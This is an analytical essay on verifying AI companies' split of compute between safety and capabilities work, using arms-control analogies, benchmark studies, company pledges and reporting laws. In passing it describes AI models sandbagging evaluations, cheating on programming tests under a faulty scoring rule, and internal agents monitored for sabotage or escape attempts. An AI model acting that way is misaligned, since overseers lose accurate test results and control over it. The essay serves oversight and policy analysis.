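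Suppose a plant begins the year with 500 kilograms of plutonium, receives 120 and ships 90. It should end with 530. If inspectors measure 527, the missing 3 kilograms are "material unaccounted for", which may be a theft or only a measurement error. If measurement errors follow a normal distribution, and the agency wants to catch 95% of diversions while raising a false alarm in only 5% of honest years, the smallest diversion it can catch is 3.3 times the standard deviation of the measurement. To catch a loss of 8 kilograms, which is one "significant quantity" of plutonium, the standard deviation must be no more than about 2.4 kilograms. At a large plant with a standard deviation of 8 kilograms, the smallest diversion the agency could catch at the same rates would be about 26 kilograms, more than three significant quantities. Cameras and seals help detect some of the diversions that accounting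 would miss.

The model agreement also covers diversion "for purposes unknown", so inspectors do not have to show that missing plutonium went into a bomb. If a state can't account for the plutonium, that is reason enough to pursue the matter.

Baker finds that the strongest version of this system has had no known major failures. An earlier version focused on declared facilities and repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones, and Iraq came close to building nuclear weapons despite inspections. The record is encouraging but incomplete, because it can't include undiscovered violations.

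The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, does define a weapon by purpose. Under Article II, any toxic chemical, or any precursor used to make one, is a chemical weapon unless it is intended for a permitted purpose, such as industry, medicine or protection against chemical attack, and its type and quantity are consistent with that purpose. Lawyers call this the general purpose criterion. It covers poisons not yet invented as well as chlorine, which purifies drinking water but has also killed soldiers.

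Inspectors mostly check compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention's rule on types and quantities of chemicals. The convention lists chemicals in three schedules and requires states to declare plants that handle more than set amounts. Thiodiglycol, for example, is used to make both ink and mustard gas. A factory that held far more of it than its ink sales could explain would have trouble claiming a peaceful purpose, even if no document mentioned weapons.

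Some uses leave no such discrepancy. Chlorine is too common to be listed in the convention's schedules, so routine inspectors do not track it. In 2021, investigators from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which administers the convention, found reasonable grounds to believe that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped chlorine on the town of Saraqib in 2018. By then, the chemical's use had made its purpose obvious. Defining a weapon by its purpose makes a ban broad, but inspectors still need something to measure. The Biological Weapons Convention has a similar definition and, as Help Net Security notes, has gone decades without a working verification regime.

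### Detection in time to respond

Inspectors in these cases mainly checked how equipment was configured, how much of something existed and where it was. They could miss violations, so governments needed a standard for how much doubt to accept. Paul Nitze, a veteran American negotiator, gave the best-known one when the Senate considered the INF Treaty in 1988. He called verification effective if the United States could detect any militarily significant violation early enough to respond and deny the other side the benefit of the violation.

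One secretly restored B-52 could carry up to 20 cruise missiles, or about 1.3% of New START's limit of 1,550 deployed warheads. Thirty could carry 600, or about 39%. By Nitze's test, inspectors might safely miss one bomber, but they would have to notice a programme to restore thirty before it was far advanced. Baker also argues that harmful defection becomes much more likely if states cannot catch defectors quickly and reliably.

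Whether a violation is "militarily significant" is still a political judgement, as the 1963 dispute over the number of inspections had shown. But with Nitze's standard, negotiators at least know they have to argue about what size of violation matters and how much time they would need to react to it.

AI has no agreed significant quantity comparable to the 8 kilograms set for plutonium. For an agreement between states, it would presumably be enough compute to give a cheater a meaningful lead. A company's safety pledge needs a different test, because the main harm from breaking it is that safety research doesn't get done. Detection would be timely if it came before the company released a model that the missing research should have made safer. Even an accurate annual report might come too late for that.

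### How far the comparison reaches

A converted bomber bears physical changes that have to be reversed in a workshop, whereas a cluster's operator can switch it to different work by starting different software. A one-off inspection is therefore much less informative for a cluster than for a bomber, though the B-52 shows that physical changes can also be easy to undo. Switched chips take time to produce anything useful, and this delay may give a verifier some of the warning that a bomber's return to the workshop gave.

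A cluster, on the other hand, can keep records of every job, including its code and data, and these can cover the months between inspections. Inspecting a B-52 showed a Russian inspector its condition on one day, and no logbook could show what it would carry in a war. Because the operator writes the cluster's records, a verifier must compare them with something else, such as the number of chip-hours the hardware could have supplied. Scher and Thiergart's chip register works this way and resembles the IAEA's accounts. Nuclear inspectors have one advantage, which is that missing plutonium still exists somewhere and they may yet find it. Once a GPU-hour has passed, the only evidence of its use is whatever the workload left behind.

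Help Net Security argues that AI verification has no signal comparable to the neutron readings, because a model's weights and code give no external sign of how it will behave. It acknowledges that computing resources leave a measurable footprint, which outsiders could use to track how much compute a country uses for military AI. That would help verify a limit on the amount of compute, but it wouldn't help much in verifying a claim that compute is used for safety research.

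Baker is more optimistic, concluding that, with enough preparation, verifying rules about AI chips would be no harder than tasks nuclear inspectors have already managed. But one of his example rules would stop training when a model reaches a set level of skill at cyberattacks, and the other would require certain kinds of training for autonomous weapons models. A verifier could check either rule without classifying a workload as safety or capabilities research. His conclusion therefore supports inspecting AI compute more than it supports verifying the purpose of that compute.

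The presumption in SALT II and START would be easier to apply to AI. A verifier could count all research compute as capabilities compute unless the company showed otherwise, just as every Myasishchev counted as a bomber until its owner altered it. The verifier would not have to prove bad intent, but some genuine safety work would be counted as capabilities work.

It is less clear what the company could show. Nuclear bombing needs equipment that conventional bombing does not, so technicians could disable the B-1B for nuclear missions and leave it fit for conventional ones. Safety research and capabilities research use the same equipment. In the earlier example of two teams running the same script, any change to the chips that stopped the product team's run would also stop the safety team's.

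## What counts as safety compute

A company that wants credit for safety compute has to use the work itself as evidence, because it cannot use the chips. The sceptics' premise about code implies that a verifier could read every line and still be unable to classify the work reliably. How far this is true depends on how "safety compute" is defined. It could mean compute that researchers intended to make AI safer, compute spent on a recognised safety topic, compute that did little for capabilities, or compute whose results somebody later used for safety. Each definition gives the wrong answer in some cases.

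### Intention, topic, effect and use

Intention is probably closest to what people mean by safety research. But sincere safety researchers can speed up capabilities work, and some of them worry about it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute studies the theory of alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue the goals people want. Ngo (2024) recalls in *Defining alignment research* that the institute kept some of this work secret because it might advance capabilities. A test of intention would count such research as safety even if it led to a much more capable model. It would also exclude the work of an engineer who, only because a bank demanded it, trains a model to refuse to help with fraud.

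Intentions are hard to observe, so people tend to look at who did the work instead. In *Safetywashing*, a study of how safety tests relate to general ability, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) complain that research by safety teams or famous safety researchers counts as safety research by default. They write that some of it is only "one reframing and a new author list away" from looking like an ordinary capabilities paper.

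A list of approved topics is easier to apply, because a verifier can compare it with a project description. However, a project can make progress on an approved topic solely by making a model more capable. Scalable oversight, for example, is the study of how to supervise AI systems whose work people cannot fully check. Researchers have tested its methods on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. A company could raise its GPQA score by training a model that knows more physics, and the whole run might count as safety compute under a topic list. Lists also differ in length. IFP would let companies move resources into making society more resilient, which could include training a model to repair insecure software.

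A definition by effect avoids both problems but creates others. Suppose a safety team finds that a faulty scoring rule has been rewarding a model for cheating on programming tests. The team corrects the rule and retrains the model, which then cheats less and writes better software. Under this definition, the retraining does not count as safety compute because it improved capabilities. Training a model only to read chest X-rays may not improve general capabilities, but it does not improve AI safety either. Ngo calls such work applications research and thinks most machine learning research falls into that category.

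Classifying compute by how its results are later used would exclude failed research. A team might spend a month testing whether one model can detect another's sabotage, find that the method doesn't work, and see nobody use the result. Most people would still call that safety research. This classification would also make a company's safety share depend on what others do with its published results. If a rival used one to improve a product, the first company's safety share would fall.

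Ngo doubts that anyone can sort research by its effects, because great discoveries often connect fields in ways nobody foresees. Alignment researchers also disagree about which effects are good. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who thinks alignment is extremely difficult, regards most existing research as useless or harmful, while Paul Christiano has defended developing training from human feedback. Two such experts could read the same code, agree about what it does, and still classify it differently, so more access would not help the verifier here.

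Ngo would instead ask what kind of question the research addresses. Most machine-learning research tries to improve a model's average performance, whereas alignment researchers mainly want to prevent its worst behaviour, which may be very rare. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) draws a similar distinction and adds that a safety researcher learns more from the 0.1% of cases in which a model failed than from a benchmark score of 99.9%. Ngo also asks whether the research tries to understand a model's internal reasoning or only its behaviour. He puts building larger models at one end of the resulting spectrum and the abstract theory of intelligent agents at the other.

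A verifier could partly check the first criterion, since code usually shows whether an experiment measures average scores or searches for failures. But a shop that wants its ordering software never to send a customer 500 refrigerators also cares about the worst case, for commercial reasons. Ngo concedes that placing any field on his grid is subjective. He also offers a spectrum, while a report on compute needs separate totals for safety and other work, so someone would have to decide where to draw the line between them.

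### Any positive effect, or a large one

Dean and Larsen define capabilities compute by its effect, so any workload that improves capabilities at all counts. Their central cases are conducting experiments to improve algorithms and data, generating or filtering data, training more capable models, and internal inference (running models for the company's own staff and agents) that serves any of these.

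They admit that a precise definition is difficult and that there are many edge cases, and they devote a supplement to defining the boundary. They think the exact wording matters little as long as a company cannot use compute classed as non-capabilities for work that greatly improves capabilities. This standard is weaker than "any positive effect". Their category definitions are also looser, since non-capabilities research may have "minimal" effects on capabilities and safety inference need only avoid "significant" ones.

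The difference matters because almost any experiment on a model teaches researchers something about building models. If auditors took "any" literally, very little safety research would qualify. They would have to apply a threshold instead, and two competent auditors could set it differently. A company and its auditor could settle many disputes in advance by agreeing on worked examples, much as Soviet and American negotiators listed bomber types by name.

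The AI Futures Project suggests one way to avoid an all-or-nothing answer. Auditors would check that safety compute went to safety research and estimate how much the company could gain by using any resulting capabilities insights in its best models. The regulator would then adjust the required safety share to allow for that gain. The group prefers a different scheme based on publishing the research. In its forecasts, it assumes that a company that spends 25% of its compute on safety research gains as much capability as it would from spending another 5% on capabilities research, so one-fifth of the safety compute in effect goes to capabilities. A strict reading of Dean and Larsen's rule would count all 25 points as capabilities compute, while a proportional rule would count only five. The actual fraction would surely vary from project to project.

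### Six hard cases

**Training from human feedback.** People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the developer trains the main model to produce answers that the second model scores highly. Ngo notes that this makes language models more obedient and better at carrying out tasks coherently. The comparisons are the best evidence of whether a run served safety or capabilities. If they concerned only how to respond to requests for weapons advice, and the model's coding and mathematics scores stayed the same, there is a good case for counting the run as safety compute. If people picked the more useful answer, the run was product development. If a run includes both kinds of comparison, Dean and Larsen's rule would classify all of it as capabilities.

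Interpretability researchers study what happens inside a model as it produces an answer. They may find signs that it is deceiving its users, but what they learn can also help them improve its performance. Ngo gives the example of activation steering, which alters a model's internal signals while it runs. A workload that only looks for deception, and whose results go to the people deciding whether to release the model, would normally count as safety. It would count as capabilities if the company used the findings to choose training data or redesign the next model. When the workload finishes, the verifier may not know how the findings will be used. A study of how a model does arithmetic, for example, could serve either purpose.

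**Dangerous-capability evaluations** test whether a model could help someone, for example, build a biological weapon or break into a computer network. They are safety work when a company uses the results to decide whether to release a model, but part of capabilities research when it uses them to pick the most capable of several training runs. Some evaluations also require training. The AI Futures Project worries that companies might make their models underperform on tests of AI research ability, and suggests that evaluators could expose this by training the models on AI research tasks. This would also produce a better AI researcher. The compute should count as safety if the evaluators delete that copy of the model, but not if the company puts it to work.

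**Misuse classifiers.** Companies use classifiers, which are models that sort things into categories, to catch customers' attempts to misuse their products. Dean and Larsen give them a separate category, which seems sensible because running them protects the public but involves no research. A company that doubles its customer traffic may also need twice as much compute for classifiers without having put any more effort into safety. Categorizing the work is harder if the company runs the same classifier over its training data to remove instructions for making pathogens. Dean and Larsen list data filtering as a central case of capabilities work, but this filtering may not fit their definition, because removing those instructions would not make the model more capable.

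**Monitoring of internal agents.** AI agents inside a company can write code and launch experiments, and a second model may monitor them for sabotage or attempts to escape control. Monitoring that only raises alarms looks like safety compute. But if the monitor also reports ordinary programming errors, it makes the agents more productive, and if the company trains the agents on the monitor's verdicts, the monitor becomes part of their training. Even monitoring that only raises alarms could be counted as part of capabilities research, because it allows the company to hand more of that research to agents. Dean and Larsen's proposed log would link each monitoring job to the workload it monitors, so an auditor could at least add up the compute used for monitoring, however it is classified.

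**Automated alignment research.** To automate safety research, a company first has to train a model that is good at research, and such a model is unlikely to be good only at safety research. That training counts as capabilities compute under almost any definition except one based on intention. Running the finished model on safety questions is easier to count as safety compute, provided that its findings do not go straight into the next model. Ngo expects big breakthroughs in alignment to be fairly simple and easy to recognise, which makes him optimistic that people could check automated work. If he is right, an auditor could also more easily tell whether millions of GPU-hours had produced any safety research. But a theory of how neural networks reason would probably also help people build them.

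In most of these cases, the later use of the results shows whether the compute was for safety when the code alone does not. A verifier who can see where the data came from, who received the results and which later runs used them should be able to classify many of these cases. Interpretability and automated research are the hardest to classify because their most valuable product may be an idea, which leaves no file to trace.

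### Measuring the overlap

A number would be easier to enforce than a judgement about each project. In 2024, Ren and colleagues tried to measure how much safety tests overlap with general ability. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, which are standard tests of skills such as mathematics and common-sense reasoning. They then calculated the weighted combination of scores on which the models differed most. This "capabilities score" accounted for about 71% of the variation in the models' benchmark scores. Finally, they ranked the models by capabilities score and by each safety benchmark, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 1 means the rankings are identical, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other.

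About half of the safety benchmarks correlated strongly with general capability. The correlation was 0.82 for a test of ethical knowledge, 0.81 for a test of truthfulness about common misconceptions, and 0.78 for GPQA. Two tests of how well chatbots satisfy human preferences scored 0.79 and 0.62. For comparison, capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 0.68 on average. A company could therefore report better results on many safety tests just by training a larger model.

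Other benchmarks correlated negatively with capability. Resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards, had correlations between −0.28 and −0.43. Tests of knowledge useful for biological, chemical and cyber weapons had correlations between −0.81 and −0.88, because more capable models knew more of the dangerous material and less knowledge counted as safer.

*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) proposes using such a correlation as a test. A fund would pay only for projects whose measured correlation with capabilities fell below a set threshold. However, Ren and colleagues' method measures the correlation for a benchmark across dozens of models, not for a project. Someone would have to choose a benchmark to represent each project, and that choice could decide the result. Ren and colleagues also left out transparency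 research and the detection of hidden triggers in models, because these fields had no well-established benchmarks. They also point out that a low correlation doesn't show that a benchmark is good. A benchmark that measured something unrelated to both safety and capabilities would probably pass.

Later work gives more reasons for caution. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong et al., 2026) tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that safety benchmarks supposedly measuring the same thing often ranked the models quite differently. BBQ-accuracy, often the only social bias result that companies report with a new commercial model, agreed more closely with tests of reasoning than with other tests of bias. Vague definitions may be part of the problem. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) found that only 38% of the benchmarks it reviewed had definitions or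 measures based on an established framework, regulation or social standard.

The correlation can also change with the scoring rule and the set of models compared. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared a standard test of knowledge with R-Judge, a benchmark in which a model judges whether recorded actions by AI agents were unsafe. Across 20 models, the correlation was 0.71 when R-Judge was scored by average accuracy on safe and unsafe recordings, but 0.16 when the same answers were scored by the share of safe recordings that the model correctly judged safe. With only the first nine models, this second figure had been 0.85. A company that could choose the scoring rule and the comparison models might be able to put its benchmark on either side of a threshold.

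The correlation is therefore a poor test of purpose. It is more useful for exposing weak evidence, since a company that cites a higher GPQA score as proof of its safety work has shown very little. For a workload that changes a particular model, a verifier would do better to test that model before and after. If a run raises the share of harmful requests the model refuses from 70% to 90%, while its general capability scores change by less than the measurement error, that is reasonable evidence for safety compute, however the benchmarks correlate across other models. Refusals alone would not be enough, because a model that refuses everything would score 100%. This method also does not work for research that produces an idea instead of a changed model.

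### One disclosure, several safety shares

Dean and Larsen's example of a company that is not slowing down shows how much the definition can matter. Of the company's compute, 64% goes to capabilities research, 19% to serving customers, 4% to safeguard classifiers and 4% to non-capabilities research. Another 2% goes to customer inference that later feeds into training, which brings capabilities compute to 66%. The remaining 7% is idle, for example because chips are spares or not yet switched on.

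The safety share is 4% if only non-capabilities research counts, and 8% if classifiers count too. A company that excluded classifiers in spring and included them in autumn could announce that it had doubled its safety compute without changing how it used any compute. Relabelling a quarter of its capabilities research as safety would add another 16 percentage points.

| What the company counts as safety | Safety share | Capabilities research |
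|---|---|---|
| Non-capabilities research only | 4% | 64% |
| The same, plus classifiers | 8% | 64% |
| Non-capabilities research, plus a quarter of capabilities research | 20% | 48% |
| All of these | 24% | 48% |

A company that defined safety by topic could relabel human-feedback training and scalable oversight as safety compute in good faith, since both have passed for safety research. The safety share also depends on whether idle chips are counted. The 24% is a share of all the company's compute, but as a share of the 93% in use it is almost 26%. A company in this position would miss a 25% minimum on the first calculation and meet it on the second.

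Even the 4% figure is not a reliable minimum or maximum for safety research. It may include applications research unrelated to safety, such as the X-ray model, and it leaves out safety research that also improved capabilities. A company that wanted its figures to be clear could separately report work that advanced both safety and capabilities, and state which definition of safety research it used. If it changed the definition, it could recalculate earlier figures, as firms do when they change an accounting rule.

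The definition of safety compute matters less for a limit on capabilities research. Moving from the narrowest to the widest definition in the table multiplies the safety share by six but reduces the capabilities share by only a quarter, to 48%. A company that had promised to cut capabilities research to 20% would still be far over its limit.

Overlap between safety and capabilities research matters more once a slowdown takes effect. If one-fifth of safety compute also advances capabilities, the 4% in Dean and Larsen's example adds the equivalent of 0.8 points to capabilities research that already takes 64%. Under the AI Futures Project's proposed minimums, a company would devote 70% of its compute to customers, 25% to safety and at most 5% to capabilities research. The same rate of overlap would then add the equivalent of five points, doubling the company's effective capabilities compute.

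## Promises and legal reporting duties

OpenAI made the best-known promise to set aside compute for safety in July 2023, when it announced a Superalignment team to find ways of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. It said it was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to the problem. It disbanded the team less than a year later.

Kahn's (2024) Fortune report, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cites half a dozen people familiar with the team's work who said it never received anything close to 20%. OpenAI reassessed its compute budgets every quarter, and researchers could request extra "flex" capacity in between. The same people said executives routinely turned down the team's requests for more, although its budget was far below the promised level. Jan Leike, who had led the team with Ilya Sutskever, wrote publicly after resigning that it had sometimes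 struggled for compute. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment.

### Disputes over the 20%

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) gives two versions of the promise, one with no time limit and one that adds "over the next four years". One of Kahn's sources said the team never had a clear way of calculating the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% in each, or 1% or 2% in the first three years and most of the compute in the fourth.

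Suppose OpenAI had secured enough chips by July 2023 to supply 100 million GPU-hours a year. If the promise meant 20% each year, the team should have received 20 million GPU-hours in its first year. If it meant 5% each year, the team should have received 5 million. If OpenAI planned to provide most of the compute near the end, the first-year amount might have been only 1 million. A team that had used 1.5 million GPU-hours by July 2024 would have been far behind under the first two readings but ahead of schedule under the third.

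The word "secured" is also vague, since it could include chips that OpenAI had ordered but not yet received. "To date" fixed the amount in July 2023, however much compute the company bought later. If OpenAI's supply had doubled every year, from 100 million GPU-hours in the first year to 800 million in the fourth, then even on the most generous reading, safety work would have received 2.5% of the fourth year's supply, far less than readers who remembered only "20%" might have expected.

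It was also unclear whose work would count toward the promise. Kahn's sources measured what the Superalignment team received, but OpenAI had promised the compute to the problem of aligning superintelligence and expected many teams to contribute. OpenAI could not easily have counted its ordinary work on making ChatGPT safer, because it described the new team's work as an addition to that. But its stated goal was to build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher", so it could have met much of its promise by training a model that was also good at capabilities research.

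These ambiguities make a breach harder to prove, but they do little to explain the reported refusals. A company that planned to provide most of the compute in the fourth year would be unlikely to have disbanded the team in the first year, unless it intended the compute for other teams. The case against OpenAI is therefore fairly strong, although it depends largely on anonymous sources. The sources told Kahn that they feared losing their jobs or shares. OpenAI had forced departing employees to sign agreements that let it take back their equity if they criticised the company. Sam Altman, the chief executive, said that OpenAI had never enforced this provision and was changing the paperwork.

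To check the promise, an outsider would have needed to know how much compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023 and how much the eligible teams had used since. OpenAI published neither number. The public learned of the shortfall from employees, and even they could not say exactly how much compute the company had promised them.

### Percentages for monitoring

The companies' statements in 2026 are no easier to compare. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that his company had always devoted "a substantial fraction" of its efforts to studying and addressing AI risks and informing the public about them. He gave no number for that fraction, and "efforts" could mean staff, money or compute.

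Anthropic did give a figure for safety monitoring that September, which Scripps News reported as between 6% and 12% of the company's computing resources, "depending on the task". If the share varies with the task, the figure may describe the extra compute that monitoring adds to each kind of work Anthropic monitors. But a reader could also take it to mean that up to 12% of all Anthropic's compute goes to monitoring, which would be a much larger commitment.

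OpenAI was clearer about its denominator, estimating in August 2026 that its monitoring used roughly 20% of "the inference compute being monitored". It said that this overhead varied substantially between training and evaluation workloads. The company required monitoring whenever its more capable models used software tools during evaluations or reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results. Staff were expected to pause the activity if they could not establish within 30 minutes that an alarm from the monitor was false.

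Whether OpenAI or Anthropic uses more compute for monitoring depends on what Anthropic's percentages refer to. At OpenAI's ratio, a developer that uses 100 million GPU-hours in a quarter, including 15 million for inference it monitors, would use 3 million for monitoring, or 3% of its total. At Anthropic's percentages, the same developer would use 6 to 12 million if they refer to all its compute, but only 0.9 to 1.8 million if they refer to the monitored inference.

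Neither percentage covers safety research. The costs of monitoring and misuse classifiers both rise with the amount of work the models do. Scripps News reports that about 30,000 agents are at work at Anthropic at any given time.

### The announcements of 30 November

On 30 November 2026 both companies made further statements about slowing down. Anthropic said it had postponed its next model's pre-training, the first and usually largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. In the announcement, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that developers must slow down enough to build AI safely, though he considers a complete pause infeasible and undesirable. According to Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says*, no security incident prompted the delay, and the company will extend it if safety and security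 are not good enough by January.

Anthropic is also shifting staff towards safety. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company had already moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others. Most of the first group came from the reinforcement learning, pre-training and inference teams. Transfers like these are good evidence of changed priorities, and former colleagues could contradict a false account of them. But they don't show how many chips the new safety staff can use, and access to chips was the subject of the Superalignment team's complaint.

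An outsider would also struggle to check the delay itself. A company can postpone one training run and use the same chips to experiment on smaller models, train an existing model further or serve customers. Some of that work would advance capabilities. Anthropic's records could show when pre-training began and what ran in the meantime, but the public will see only the finished model's release date, which depends on many other things.

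Anthropic also promised that for the first 14 days after training each new model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for "research aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models". This wording comes from Amodei's essay, as quoted by the blogger Reece (2026) in *Today's AI safety posts*. Amodei recommends waiting 60 to 90 days, according to Global News, but argues that even a short wait stops a new model from immediately improving its successor. Anthropic may lengthen the period over time.

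The word "aimed" suggests that whether Anthropic keeps this promise depends on the intention behind the research. Suppose that on the third day a safety team uses the new model to find a faulty scoring rule like the one in the earlier example, and correcting it improves the next model's programming as well as its honesty. The team may have kept the promise, since its aim was honesty, but Anthropic would still have used the new model to improve its successor. An auditor could read the team's requests in a log but would have to judge its aim. A ban on all internal use for 14 days would be easier to check, but it would also stop staff from testing the model.

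The public may not know when the 14 days begin, because developers often continue training a model after its main run and Anthropic presumably decides for itself which models advance the frontier. Outside evaluators working inside the company could check both points.

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The company would measure progress towards these limits partly by perplexity, which indicates how well a model predicts the next word of a text. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that the proposal names nobody to verify compliance, and that outsiders cannot check OpenAI's perplexity figures because they come from its internal code. OpenAI's chief scientist has also admitted that perplexity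 is hard to compare between companies. Even a reliable score would measure only how good a model was, and two companies with the same score might divide their compute quite differently.

OpenAI also said that in September it had suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models to concentrate on safety, and that this had hurt its competitive position. According to Diario TI, it argued that without shared standards, a company that slows down on its own cannot know whether its rivals are doing the same. Its rivals also cannot tell what OpenAI used its chips for during the suspension.

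### What the law makes developers report

The European Union's AI Act and the frontier AI laws of California and New York require developers to report on their models, but not to report how they divide their compute between safety, capabilities and other purposes. The same was true of Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025.

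| Law | Compute threshold | Compute figures to report | Who receives the reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ FLOP for the strictest duties | Compute used to train each model, with training time and energy use | The EU's AI Office and national authorities, on request |
| California, SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations | None | The public and the state's Office of Emergency Services |
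| New York, RAISE Act | More than 10²⁶ operations | None | The public and an office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | More than 10²⁶ operations for most models; 10²⁰ operations per second for clusters | Total computing power of each large cluster | The US Department of Commerce |

**The EU AI Act** requires the most detail about individual models. Annex XI lists the technical documentation that a provider of a general-purpose model must keep, including the model's design and training process, what it is designed to optimise for, the origin of its data, and the computational resources used to train it. A provider whose model passes 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute must also notify the European Commission within two weeks, test the model for serious risks, and report serious incidents.

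These records cover finished models, so they leave out most research compute. If OpenAI's training figures for 2024 had covered only the final runs that Epoch AI counted, a regulator who added them up would have missed roughly nine-tenths of the company's spending on research compute. The documentation would help classify a particular run, since the data and the training objective are good evidence of its likely effect. It would not show how much compute safety researchers used on experiments that never became part of a released model.

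Whether compute counts toward the EU threshold depends partly on its purpose. Under Recital 111, an explanatory passage in the Act, training compute includes compute used before a model's release for activities "intended to enhance the capabilities of the model." Suppose a developer uses 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train a model and another 0.5 × 10²⁴ to teach it to refuse dangerous requests. The total is 1.02 × 10²⁵, just over the threshold. If the developer left out the refusal training as a safety measure, the reported total would be just under it. This hardly matters for leading developers' largest models, which are far above the threshold, but it shows that sorting compute by purpose is already a difficulty under existing law.

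A voluntary code of practice that accompanies the Act addresses safety compute more directly. Developers that sign its safety and security chapter, as OpenAI and Anthropic have, commit to giving the people who manage serious risks appropriate resources, including computational resources. The code sets no minimum share of compute for safety and includes no commitment to publish the share. The Commission can request further information that it needs to assess compliance with the Act, and can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It might therefore be able to request allocation records, but it receives no routine report that contains them.

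**California's SB 53**, in force since January 2026, mainly addresses catastrophic risk. Its heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework for assessing and reducing such risks, and a report with each new frontier model that summarises the results. They must also send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally, normally every three months. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

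A large developer could make a compute pledge enforceable under SB 53 by including it in its published framework, which the law requires it to follow. Companies have little reason to do so voluntarily. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, a commentary on Amodei's proposals, thezvi complains that Anthropic wrote a separate compliance framework for SB 53 alongside its own safety policy. A pledge made only in a company's own policy or in a blog post does not automatically become part of the framework that the law enforces.

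Lying about safety compute might still be illegal in California. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. A developer that claimed to spend 10% of its compute on preventing catastrophes, while knowing the figure was 2%, could be violating this law. Good faith would be an easy defence for a promise as vague as OpenAI's 20%. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, whereas 1% of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026 was about $90 million. The fine alone would not deter a company from exaggerating, though the publicity might.

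SB 53 also protects employees who work on critical safety risks if they tell the authorities about violations of the law or specific and substantial dangers. This would have helped Kahn's sources only a little, because they spoke to a journalist and a broken promise about compute is not obviously a violation or a specific danger.

**New York's RAISE Act** takes effect on 1 January 2027. As amended, it closely follows California's law and has the same revenue threshold for large developers. These developers must publish how they manage severe risks and report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours. A new, dedicated office in the Department of Financial Services will oversee them, and penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The office could learn to interpret compute records, but the Act does not require developers to supply them.

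Executive Order 14110 came closest to showing a government how much compute each developer had. Companies had to report their plans for training the most powerful models, their measures for protecting those models, and the results of safety tests. Anyone who acquired or possessed a very large cluster also had to report its location and total computing power. The threshold for clusters was 10²⁰ operations per second, or about 50,500 Nvidia H100 chips at the full speed Baker and colleagues give. A cluster of that size could in theory perform 10²⁶ operations in less than 12 days.

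With those reports, officials could have estimated how many GPU-hours a developer's large clusters could supply and compared that total with the training runs the developer described. The total, which excluded smaller clusters, would have been the denominator for calculating the share of compute used for safety. But the order gave officials no way to find out how many of the GPU-hours left over from those runs went to safety research.

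### Proposals for further disclosure

The Institute for Progress (IFP) published 23 recommendations on automated research in August 2026. The first is that frontier companies and industry bodies should publicly share information about the trends and risks of such research. The second is that Congress should legislate for transparency about how companies manage those risks, report incidents, protect whistleblowers and specify their models' behaviour. Other recommendations would give the government more capacity to use this information. IFP proposes that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, have a budget of at least $84 million a year and form a consortium with industry to develop verification technology.

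IFP's version of pacing, in which companies move resources out of risky automated research, depends on information about compute. IFP thinks that AI could still improve much faster than it does today, so rapid progress alone would not show that a company had refused to move resources. An official would need figures on how the company used its compute before and after the threshold.

Under current laws, that official would have no baseline figure unless the company had chosen to publish one. A company that expected such a policy could also label more of its existing work as risky research, then relabel it later to make the reallocation look large. Regular disclosure under a fixed definition would make this harder, especially if it began well before any threshold applied. IFP leaves open which research activities pacing should cover and whether the government should try to influence where the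 freed resources go. To write a reporting duty, lawmakers would have to settle at least the first question.

Amodei wants legislation that goes beyond disclosure and has five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on models that improve their successors, and control over the overall pace of development. According to Mathur, regulators could block a commercial release, and even training or internal use, if they judged the risks unacceptable. The embedded evaluators matter most for claims about compute, because evaluators with employee-level access could see budgets and refused requests as well as published totals.

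Anthropic has given some outside evaluators access. In October 2026 it agreed to an independent assessment by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. According to Global News, METR reported in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. Outsiders can therefore investigate sensitive facts about a company's research if the company cooperates. But thezvi argues that Anthropic and OpenAI have not given evaluators the full employee-like access they promised, because even a well-meaning company has intellectual property to protect.

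## Auditing a company's own records of compute use

A developer's internal records could show how it divides its compute, but no current law requires it to hand them over routinely. In November 2026, Dean and Larsen proposed that companies keep these records in a standard form, publish the totals every two weeks and let an independent auditor check them. Lifland had argued for such disclosures a week earlier. He thinks nearly every plan to slow AI development needs them, except plans to switch the chips off. Without an audit, a company could break almost any rule on compute undetected. He considers public disclosure less essential than the audit itself.

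Anthropic has promised to wait 14 days before using a new model for capabilities research. To check this, an auditor would have to know which model each internal workload ran and that the list of workloads was complete.

### From a log to a published share

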